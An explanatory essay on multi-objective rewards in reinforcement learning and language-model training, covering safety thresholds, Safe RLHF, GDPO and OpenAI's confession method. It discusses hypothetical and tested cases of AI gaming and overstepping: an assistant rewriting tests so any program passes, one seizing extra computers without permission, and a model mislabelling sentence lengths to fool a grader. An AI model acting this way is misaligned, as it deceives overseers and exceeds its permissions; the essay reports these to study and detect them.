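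Even accurate Q-values show only where an agent expects its reward to come from. Suppose the reward component for task success counts how many automatic tests a program passes. An AI research assistant expects 8 points from fixing the program and 10 from rewriting the tests so that any program passes. If the plans are equal on all other components, the reward difference explanation for choosing to rewrite the tests is +2 for task success, which an overseer might mistake for diligence. Changing the weight on task success wouldn't make the agent prefer fixing the program, because 10w is more than 8w for any positive weight w.

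The checks that worked in Lunar Lander would also miss this problem. There, researchers noticed that a prediction didn't match the later reward or had an impossible sign. The assistant's prediction of 10 has a possible sign, and it is correct because the assistant will receive exactly 10 points if it rewrites the tests. When an agent games a reward component like this, the component keeps its original name but no longer measures what its designers wanted.

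To learn more about how the agent expects to earn the reward, an overseer could use saliency maps for each component, but these can be misleading. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent playing Gopher had just earned a reward for filling a hole. The map for that component's Q-value highlighted the scoreboard, which shows the result of filling the hole and not its cause. A map for the predicted immediate reward highlighted more relevant areas, though not precisely.

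Forecasts of events would reveal the problem more directly, for example by predicting that the assistant will soon edit the test files. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found 16 papers that explain actions through the states an agent expects to reach, and 10 that explain them through the rewards it expects. But designers would have to anticipate the kind of cheating to know which event to forecast, or examine the expected states closely enough to recognise it.

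A plan that helps with every goal is also hard to recognise from component values. For example, the assistant might consider taking control of more computers without permission:

| | Task | Praise | Yesterday's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use its own computer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Take over more computers | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | +2 | +1 | +1 |

More computing power is useful for almost anything, so every component rises and none stands out. The minimal sufficient explanation is empty because the plan has no disadvantages. Byrnes's minimum rule would not stop the plan either, because the lowest value rises from 1 to 2. An overseer could recognise the danger from these numbers only if some component penalised taking over computers.

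## Safety as a separate objective

The research assistant's overseers could have spotted its plan to take over more computers if one reward component had penalised it. In 2008, Steve Omohundro gave a similar example of an agent built only to win chess games, which might take control of other computers to play slightly better. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues examined the ethical, legal and safety frameworks that could constrain such systems, and found that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They therefore proposed giving an AI separate "alignment" objectives in addition to its main task.

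These objectives can come from different sources. One suggestion, made in a discussion of *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, is to write an ethical system as a set of rules and use the output of those rules as one reward component. Other ethical systems could supply further components, and the agent would look for the best compromise when the systems disagreed.

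Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, add an argument based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that maximised only human happiness might keep people in a pleasant cage. An objective for human autonomy would penalise this. In this way, each objective can act as a safety objective for the others.

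Treating safety as a separate objective works only if a large gain on one objective can't make up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum it can, so researchers have looked for other ways to combine objectives.

### Three rules for combining safety and performance

Suppose the hospital robot has four plans for the day. The safety component of its reward is −1 for each collision, and the table shows the expected totals for each plan.

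| Plan | Task | Safety | Sum | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | −4 | 6 | −51.2 |
| Move briskly | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Move slowly | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that adds up the two components will rush.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering puts safety first, but only up to a threshold T. For each action a, the agent calculates

min(Q_safety(a), T)

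and keeps the actions with the highest result. Among those, it takes the one with the highest task value. With a threshold of −2, rushing scores −4 and the other three plans score −2, so the robot chooses between those three and moves briskly. No number of task points would make it rush. But it also gets no credit for reducing its expected collisions from 1 to 0.2, because both are within the limit.

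A constrained decision process sets a limit d on the expected total of a cost, here the number of collisions. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J_task(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where J is an expected total. Designers often train such an agent by turning the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises

J_task(π) − λ[J_cost(π) − d]

and after each round of training the system adjusts λ (lambda), called the Lagrange multiplier:

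λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_cost(π) − d])

Here η (eta) is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while the agent stays below it. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, learns a penalty for harmful answers this way.

With a limit of 2 collisions, the robot rushes when λ is below 4/3 and moves briskly when λ is above it. If η is 0.1, a round of rushing raises λ by 0.2 and a round of moving briskly lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier therefore hovers around 4/3, and the robot rushes about a third of the time. It averages 2 collisions and 7.3 task points, which is more points than it would earn by moving briskly every day. Because the limit applies to the average, it permits days with 4 expected collisions.

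Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed a rule without a fixed limit. They called it split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It transforms each component value x and then adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Each extra point of gain adds less to the total than the one before, and each extra point of loss subtracts more. The robot moves slowly because the extra task points from moving briskly would add only 0.85 to the total, while the extra collisions would subtract 1.50. Moving briskly would be the better plan only if it earned more than 12.4 task points, and rushing only if it earned more than 10²³.

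SFELLA's choices depend heavily on the units used for each component. If the designer recorded each collision as −0.1 instead of −1, rushing would score 1.91, moving briskly 1.84 and moving slowly 1.08, so the robot would rush. A threshold must also match the units, but a designer can convert "no more than two expected collisions" from one unit to another. With SFELLA, the designer must decide how bad one unit of each component is. Smith and colleagues list this calibration as an unsolved problem.

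The rules also differ in how quickly people can adjust them. An agent that applies a threshold or SFELLA to its component values when it chooses an action responds to a new setting at once, although those values may become outdated, as they do with new weights. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier has the penalty built into its policy and needs more training to meet a new limit. However, its multiplier of 4/3 shows how many task points the robot gives up to avoid one more collision.

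### Bottles, boxes and doors

Designers can describe a robot's task but can't list everything it shouldn't disturb on the way. To address this common problem, a low-impact agent has a second objective, to change its surroundings as little as possible. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested such safety objectives in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*.

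To measure impact, the researchers used a potential Φ (phi), a number that falls as the environment moves away from its undisturbed state. In the undiscounted case, the safety reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

r_safety = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A robot gets −1 for opening a door and +1 for closing it again. Adding these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate terms and leaves only the difference between the final and initial states, so the robot can't earn points by opening and closing the door repeatedly.

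The potential also helps with thresholds. Like other non-linear rules, thresholds require the agent to track past rewards, which here means the harm it has already caused. With a potential, the agent can read that total from the current state.

The tests took place in four small simulated worlds:

- **Breakable bottles:** The agent carries two bottles along a row of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square between the ends. A dropped bottle breaks.
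- **Unbreakable bottles:** The task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it sideways takes longer and can be undone.
- **Doors:** The agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves, go through doors in 6, or go through and close them behind it in 8.

The agents received a task reward and an impact reward. Vamplew and colleagues scored them on a hidden measure that added penalties missing from the task reward, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the floor and 10 for leaving a door open. In the world with doors, the best solution is to go through them and close them. The researchers report that, on some of these problems, a single-objective agent was much harder to tune to behave safely than a multi-objective one.

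Smith and colleagues used the same four worlds to compare SFELLA with the best threshold method from the earlier work. These are the average hidden scores over 5,000 episodes of learning:

| | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 | 26.40 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 4.51 |

Only the first difference is large. The two methods did about equally well by the end of training, so SFELLA's advantage was making fewer mistakes while learning. That could matter for an agent that has to learn in the real world.

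Smith and colleagues also multiplied either the task reward or the safety reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. Including the original settings, SFELLA scored higher than the threshold method in 23 of 36 comparisons, often by very little. They conclude that SFELLA didn't clearly underperform outside the breakable-bottles task. But in Sokoban with the safety reward multiplied by 100, SFELLA scored 2.97 and the threshold method scored 10.67. With the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, both scored about −15. The threshold method probably failed there because its fixed threshold permitted the side effect at that scale.

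In a longer journal version, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) repeated each condition 100 times. SFELLA did significantly better in 5 of the 16 conditions with a rescaled safety reward and significantly worse in 2. They also tested whether SFELLA would give up some of one reward for a large gain in another. The agent had to balance food, drink and gold as the reward for gold gradually rose. At the highest level, a SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold and ended up with slightly less food and drink. An agent whose function limited the value of gains spent only 40 steps on gold. The researchers wanted an agent that responds to large rewards, but such an agent would also accept a safety loss if the task reward were large enough.

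The threshold method's weakness in the breakable-bottles task was that the agent could get stuck. An agent carrying two bottles could finish only by moving, and any move might break one. The agent sometimes got into this position while exploring and then stopped making progress. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help if its safety rule forbids the action it would choose by simply summing its rewards and it has no other usable plan.

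Thresholds are also sensitive to estimation errors. If the safety limit is −2, an error of 0.2 may make the agent reject a plan whose true safety value is −1.9 or accept one whose true value is −2.1. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy estimates caused problems for agents with such non-linear rules. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) treats sensitivity to overestimated values as a wider problem for multi-objective methods.

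Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods of this kind had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. They propose fixes and an alternative that trains the policy directly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a simpler rule, in which the agent maximises one reward and uses the next only to choose among the policies that are best for the first. They prove that their algorithms find such policies and show how to use the algorithms to impose safety constraints.

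### Is a single reward enough?

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is Enough*. They proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. In their example, an agent earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent technology and set up a company.

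Vamplew and colleagues replied that this closely resembles a well-known warning in AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They accept that a single reward might produce abilities such as imitation, but they argue that using one would be a dangerous way to build an AGI. They also object that Silver's group called for AGI research without discussing this danger.

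The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case and say that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one component. They also argue that evolution selects for reproductive success, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. This shows that evolution produced agents with several objectives, but not that every intelligent agent needs several.

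Byrnes asked a related question in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues. If an agent calculates a vector of values V and then applies a fixed function S to it, isn't it doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V)? One of the researchers replied that he wouldn't call it that, because their agent learns the values separately and combines them only when it chooses an action. He would accept the description if the agent combined the rewards before learning from them. Another reply pointed out that a lexicographic agent never combines the values.

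Two papers from 2023 help answer Byrnes's question. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out when a single reward can represent someone's goals, expressed as preferences between possible outcomes, including gambles. It can do so exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four are standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences fit together over time.

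One of the standard axioms is independence: if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when we mix both with the same third option. A limit on expected harm can violate this. With a limit of 2 collisions, the hospital prefers moving briskly to rushing. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays in the dock on tails. Rushing on the other days gives an average of 2 collisions and 5 task points, while moving briskly gives 0.5 collisions and 3 task points. Both are within the limit, so the hospital now prefers rushing, and no single reward can represent both this preference and the earlier one.

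The other paper, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, is about rules that rank policies by the expected total of each reward component. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. A single reward therefore generally can't reproduce rules that use thresholds, set strict priorities or maximise the lowest total.

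Byrnes was therefore right about a weighted sum with fixed weights, which is equivalent to a single reward. With a rule such as SFELLA, the agent still compares options by one number, but usually no single reward given at each step would produce the same ranking of policies. In the same comment, Byrnes repeated that he wanted separate values because they help with interpretability and control, and the theorems don't affect those reasons. Designers who combine the rewards in advance lose both benefits, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

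Silver's group could still use a non-linear rule if something outside the agent tracked the components and gave the agent one combined reward at the end of each episode. Vamplew and colleagues describe three drawbacks. The agent would learn slowly because it would get feedback only once per episode. It would also need to know the running totals to choose well, and if it has them, it might as well learn from them directly. The designers could also optimise only the expected utility of the returns, not the utility of the expected returns.

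These are good reasons to keep the components separate, though Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computation and that the algorithms are less mature. An unconvinced commenter on their post agreed that people need to give an AI information about human values, but asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew's team replied that a suitable single reward is very hard to specify, and that an agent trained with one may not find the best trade-off and can't adapt when values change. Designers who split the reward still have to decide what each component should measure.

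### What no component measures

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world where people care about several features that compete for limited resources, but an agent's reward includes only some of them. The paper works out when an agent that keeps optimising this reward will eventually make people worse off without limit.

Suppose the hospital cares about fast deliveries, few collisions, quiet wards and clean floors. The robot has 12 units of effort to divide among them, and the benefit from each is the natural logarithm of the effort it receives. If the reward covers only deliveries and collisions, the robot maximizes it by dividing its effort 6, 6, 0 and 0. If the designers add a component for quiet, the division becomes 4, 4, 4 and 0. The robot still puts no effort into clean floors, and the hospital's total benefit falls without limit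 as the effort spent on them approaches zero. An equal split of 3 units each would give a total benefit of about 4.4.

The example is extreme because dirty floors are not infinitely bad. If neglecting a feature can do only limited harm, each added component may help. The loss also depends on competition for resources. If the robot could clean the floors without affecting its deliveries, it would have no reason to neglect the floors. But a powerful AI system would probably find uses for most resources. Even with thresholds, constraints or SFELLA, the agent still has a reason to seek more task reward after it has dealt with the safety components it was given.

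Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to let the reward depend on the whole state of the world, so that it can discourage changes to features nobody has mentioned. Low-impact agents are based on this idea, but someone still has to decide how to measure change. The potential worked in the bottle task because it counted bottles on the floor. If it had counted only open doors, the agent could have broken bottles without any safety penalty.

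The other remedy is for people to keep updating the reward while the agent works. Vamplew and colleagues likewise expect people to get the objectives wrong at first, and want the agent to detect when it is unsure about a trade-off. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The system can identify the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. If it has time, it should ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot is flying into the machinery, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. The example assumes that the system already has an objective for animal safety. Without one, it might treat the parrot as an obstacle and not detect a trade-off at all.

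Researchers have also begun to learn moral values from people instead of writing formulas for them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a method that learns what values mean to a society as a whole and how different groups within it prioritise them. They tested it on real data about travel choices. LEMUR, the 2026 method that learns a reward model for each teacher, also allows for disagreement between people. Such methods could reduce the errors in the components and show whose priorities an agent is following. But they can learn only from the comparisons people make, so a value that doesn't affect any of those comparisons would remain unprotected.

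Smith and colleagues warn that the number of ways objectives can interact grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so an agent with many of them may be harder to predict. An agent whose objectives conflict might also gain by altering or deleting some of them. One proposed safeguard is to judge any such change by the agent's current objectives, which would usually count against removing the safety component. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to understand. They argue that separate objectives would still make the system more transparent than a single objective would, but they don't claim that this would be enough to control it.

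## Training language models on several rewards

A chatbot has to balance helpfulness against safety, much as a hospital robot has to balance fast deliveries against the risk of collisions. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful or safe an answer is, so developers train a reward model on people's judgments. Because the two goals can conflict, some developers train a separate reward model for each.

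### How judgments become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the prompt is the state, and we can treat the whole answer as one action that earns a reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores answers and, like LEMUR's reward models, learns from people's comparisons. Developers adjust this network to lower

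loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here r is the score, x the prompt, y₊ the answer people preferred and y₋ the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If y₊ scores 2 points more than y₋, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 88%. Adding 5 to every score would not change this probability, because the difference would stay the same.

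*Llama 2* (2023) describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. A person asked only which of two answers is "better" would have to weigh helpfulness against safety, and a single reward model would have to predict how they had done so. Meta therefore gave people separate guidelines for judging each quality, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons in all to train the two models. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people had judged better.

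| | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was almost as good at judging safety as the safety model. One reason may be that Meta mixed the training data. The helpfulness model also learned from safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. Meta also left out every comparison in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. A "safety score" from such a model therefore doesn't measure safety alone.

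Reward models also become outdated. As the chatbot improved, its answers became less like those the reward models had learned from, so Meta collected new comparisons using the latest chatbot's answers before each round of training.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned the harmlessness score into a constraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

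The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. A constraint needs a threshold above which an answer is unacceptable, which comparisons alone don't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss that push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

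They would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce, they limited the average instead. The language model has to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training alternates between improving the language model and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier λ, the automatic penalty described in the previous section. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also handle images, gives the update as

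ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[C] + d)

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the two count equally. If the answers remain too harmful and λ rises to 4, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that sometimes gave harmful answers. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The method also balanced the two goals better than training with a fixed weight on harm. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports a similar improvement in Alpaca-7B, but based on scores from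 learned reward and cost models, which are weaker evidence than human judgments.

A limit on the average cost still permits individual harmful answers, just as the hospital robot's limit still permits individual collisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet even this limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor to Safe RLHF requires the model to meet its limit with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

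### Scoring answers against each other

The value function that PPO needs during training is, for a language model, typically another network as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

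advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and earns 1 point, and the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more answers per prompt than with PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers to the same prompt.

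Byrnes's design gives the value function one output per component, so it has no direct counterpart in GRPO, which has no value function. Trainers could still estimate component values for a prompt by averaging each reward over the group. If half the answers are correct and 15 out of 16 are short enough, the estimates are 0.5 for correctness and about 0.94 for length. But this requires a whole group of finished answers, and it doesn't provide estimates partway through an answer.

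### What summing first loses

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add up the rewards and then calculate the advantages from the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) showed that this discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for following the required format. An answer's advantage is its total minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same even though the better answer now meets both goals.

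Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them up:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

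GDPO doesn't preserve every difference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say GDPO would not. But the separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they still sum to zero for each answer.

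A larger group shows a more important difference. Suppose a model writes 16 answers. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is too long. These are the advantages before the final rescaling:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (7 answers) | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and short (8 answers) | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct but too long (1 answer) | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO penalises the long answer as much as a wrong one, while GDPO penalises it much more. Length hardly varies within the group, so dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies the one violation.

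Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation also removes its scale. This would stop one of Shelton's television viewers from gaining control by doubling every reward. But if only one answer in a group is unsafe, its safety advantage is the same whether the designer sets the penalty at 1 or at 100. Designers can raise the weight on safety as a whole, but they can't make a catastrophic answer count more than a slightly unsafe one when each is the only unsafe answer in its group.

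### The GDPO experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models to use software tools, with one reward for the right tool calls and another for the right format. They trained each model five times and averaged the results. The smaller model reached 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. It used the correct format in 76.3% of cases with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Some developers use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which also lets totals of 1 and 2 produce different advantages. In this test, that version scored 0% on format.

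In the second task, mathematics, an answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers over the length limit.

| | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
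| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, but all three models lost some accuracy on AIME in exchange for much shorter answers. On the easier tests, the two methods differed less in accuracy, and GRPO was sometimes more accurate.

In the third task, a model wrote computer programs. Adding a reward for programs that run without errors reduced the share of faulty programs on one test from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO, and from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train models that search for information.

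### When changing a weight has little effect

Lowering the weight on length may do little to reduce a model's preference for short answers unless the reduction is large. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with a length weight of 0.75 or 0.5 instead of 1, it exceeded the length limit on AIME about as often as before. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25. Writing a short answer is much easier to learn than solving a hard problem, so the model learned to do it even when doing so earned little reward.

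Changing the reward rule worked better. The new rule gave the point for length only if the answer was also correct, so short wrong answers no longer earned it. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME was 57.7% under the new rule, compared with 53.1% under the old one and 55.4% before training. However, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% under the old rule to 12.3%. Under the new rule, lowering the weight on length steadily increased this share, as a designer would expect.

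These weights applied only during training, and each setting required a new training run. The size of a weight also didn't reliably show how much its component would influence the finished model. For example, a weight of 0.5 on length didn't necessarily mean that length would influence the model half as much as correctness.

### Weights that adjust themselves

When goals differ in difficulty, training also wastes effort on goals the model has already mastered. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the reward weights during training in response to the model's progress. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear reasoning.

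Their first method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model reaches a trade-off that no earlier version had matched. With REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm than GRPO, and extra weight on accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and slightly improved performance on the other two goals. With GRPO, the results were mixed. In GRPO's usual formula, multiplying all rewards in a group by the same number leaves every advantage unchanged, so any gains there may be due to chance.

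The second method changes the weights themselves. For each goal, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which the network's parameters should move to improve that goal. It then updates the weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Here gᵢ is the gradient for goal i, and η and μ control the speed of change. The dot product Iᵢ is large if the goal's gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. Suppose a network has only two parameters, with gradients of (3, 0) for accuracy, (2, 1) for clarity and (0, −1) for conciseness. The gradients add up to (5, 0), so the three values of I are 15, 10 and 0. If the weights start out equal and η/μ is 0.1, they become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

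In the experiment, the weight on conciseness fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost moved to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best fixed weights, while the average answer shrank from 831 tokens to 650. It reached its best trade-offs in about six fewer training steps on average than fixed weights, which needed roughly 70. The method helped much less with two other models, for which shorter answers always meant lower accuracy.

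This method gives more weight to goals that are still improving and that help the others, regardless of the designer's priorities. A safety goal might do neither. If the gradient for refusing dangerous requests points away from the gradients for helpfulness, the safety goal's I can become negative, and its weight will then shrink at every step. Lu and colleagues got better trade-offs with this method than with fixed weights when they trained models to write database queries that were both correct and secure against attack, but those two goals rarely need to conflict.

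### Conflicting goals without reward models

Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without using a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely, and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model. When there are several goals, developers can calculate a DPO loss for each and take a weighted sum.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, improved on the weighted sum with RACO, which corrects the update when goals conflict. It uses conflict-averse gradient descent, the technique that stabilised SAC-D, to find an update direction that helps the worst-off goal. The team found that this correction could favour a goal the user cared little about, so RACO limits each goal's share of the correction to the user's weight for that goal. If a user weights quality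 at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2, and their shares of the correction would be 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces conciseness's share to 0.2.

RACO was tested on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness favoured opposite answers. No update can improve both goals on such a pair alone, so any joint improvement must come from what the model learns from other pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's choices, but only RACO also improved their conciseness.

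GPT-5.1 compared answers from models trained with RACO and with two rival methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the rival. With a weight of 0.2, its lowest win rate was 43%, because some rivals became more harmless by giving up much more helpfulness.

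These methods avoid training reward models, but they also give overseers no separate score for the helpfulness or harm of a new answer. Users can choose the weights only before training, and each choice produces a different model.

### Confessions

The methods above apply several rewards to the same answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method in which the model also produces a second output with its own reward. After the model answers the user, a system message asks it for a confession, a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

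The separation is meant to remove the incentive to hide misconduct. Suppose a model earns 10 points by tricking the grader. If it lost those points by admitting the trick, it would do better to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's rule, it keeps the 10 points and earns more by confessing. Four of the researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where people can turn themselves in and collect the reward while keeping what they gained.

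OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, which might have fooled a grader, but its confession correctly reported that it had not complied. Averaged over the tests, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. If this is a share of all answers, as the wording suggests, a larger share of violations went unreported. For example, if the model had broken instructions in a quarter of its answers, it would have failed to report about 18% of those violations. OpenAI says that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as unclear instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

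OpenAI also tested what happens when the reward is easy to cheat, by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so their true quality fell. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had not complied. OpenAI argues that telling the truth was the easiest way to satisfy even a weak judge.

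A confession could reveal what a system did, which component values can't. In the earlier example of the research assistant, rewriting the tests showed up only as 2 extra points for task success. In an honest confession, the assistant would admit that it had rewritten them. But the overseers would learn this only afterwards, and OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If developers used confessions to reduce the reward for the answers, the system would again have an incentive to hide bad behaviour. A very capable system might also expect people to correct or restrict it after a confession, and OpenAI's tests don't show whether it would still be honest then.

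### Inside the trained model

Separate rewards let trainers see changes that the total alone would not show. In one run of the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues saw the length reward reach its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Average scores can still hide failures in difficult cases. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between people or missing information. By their criteria, the models recognised and handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of answers, although many of the other answers looked acceptable.

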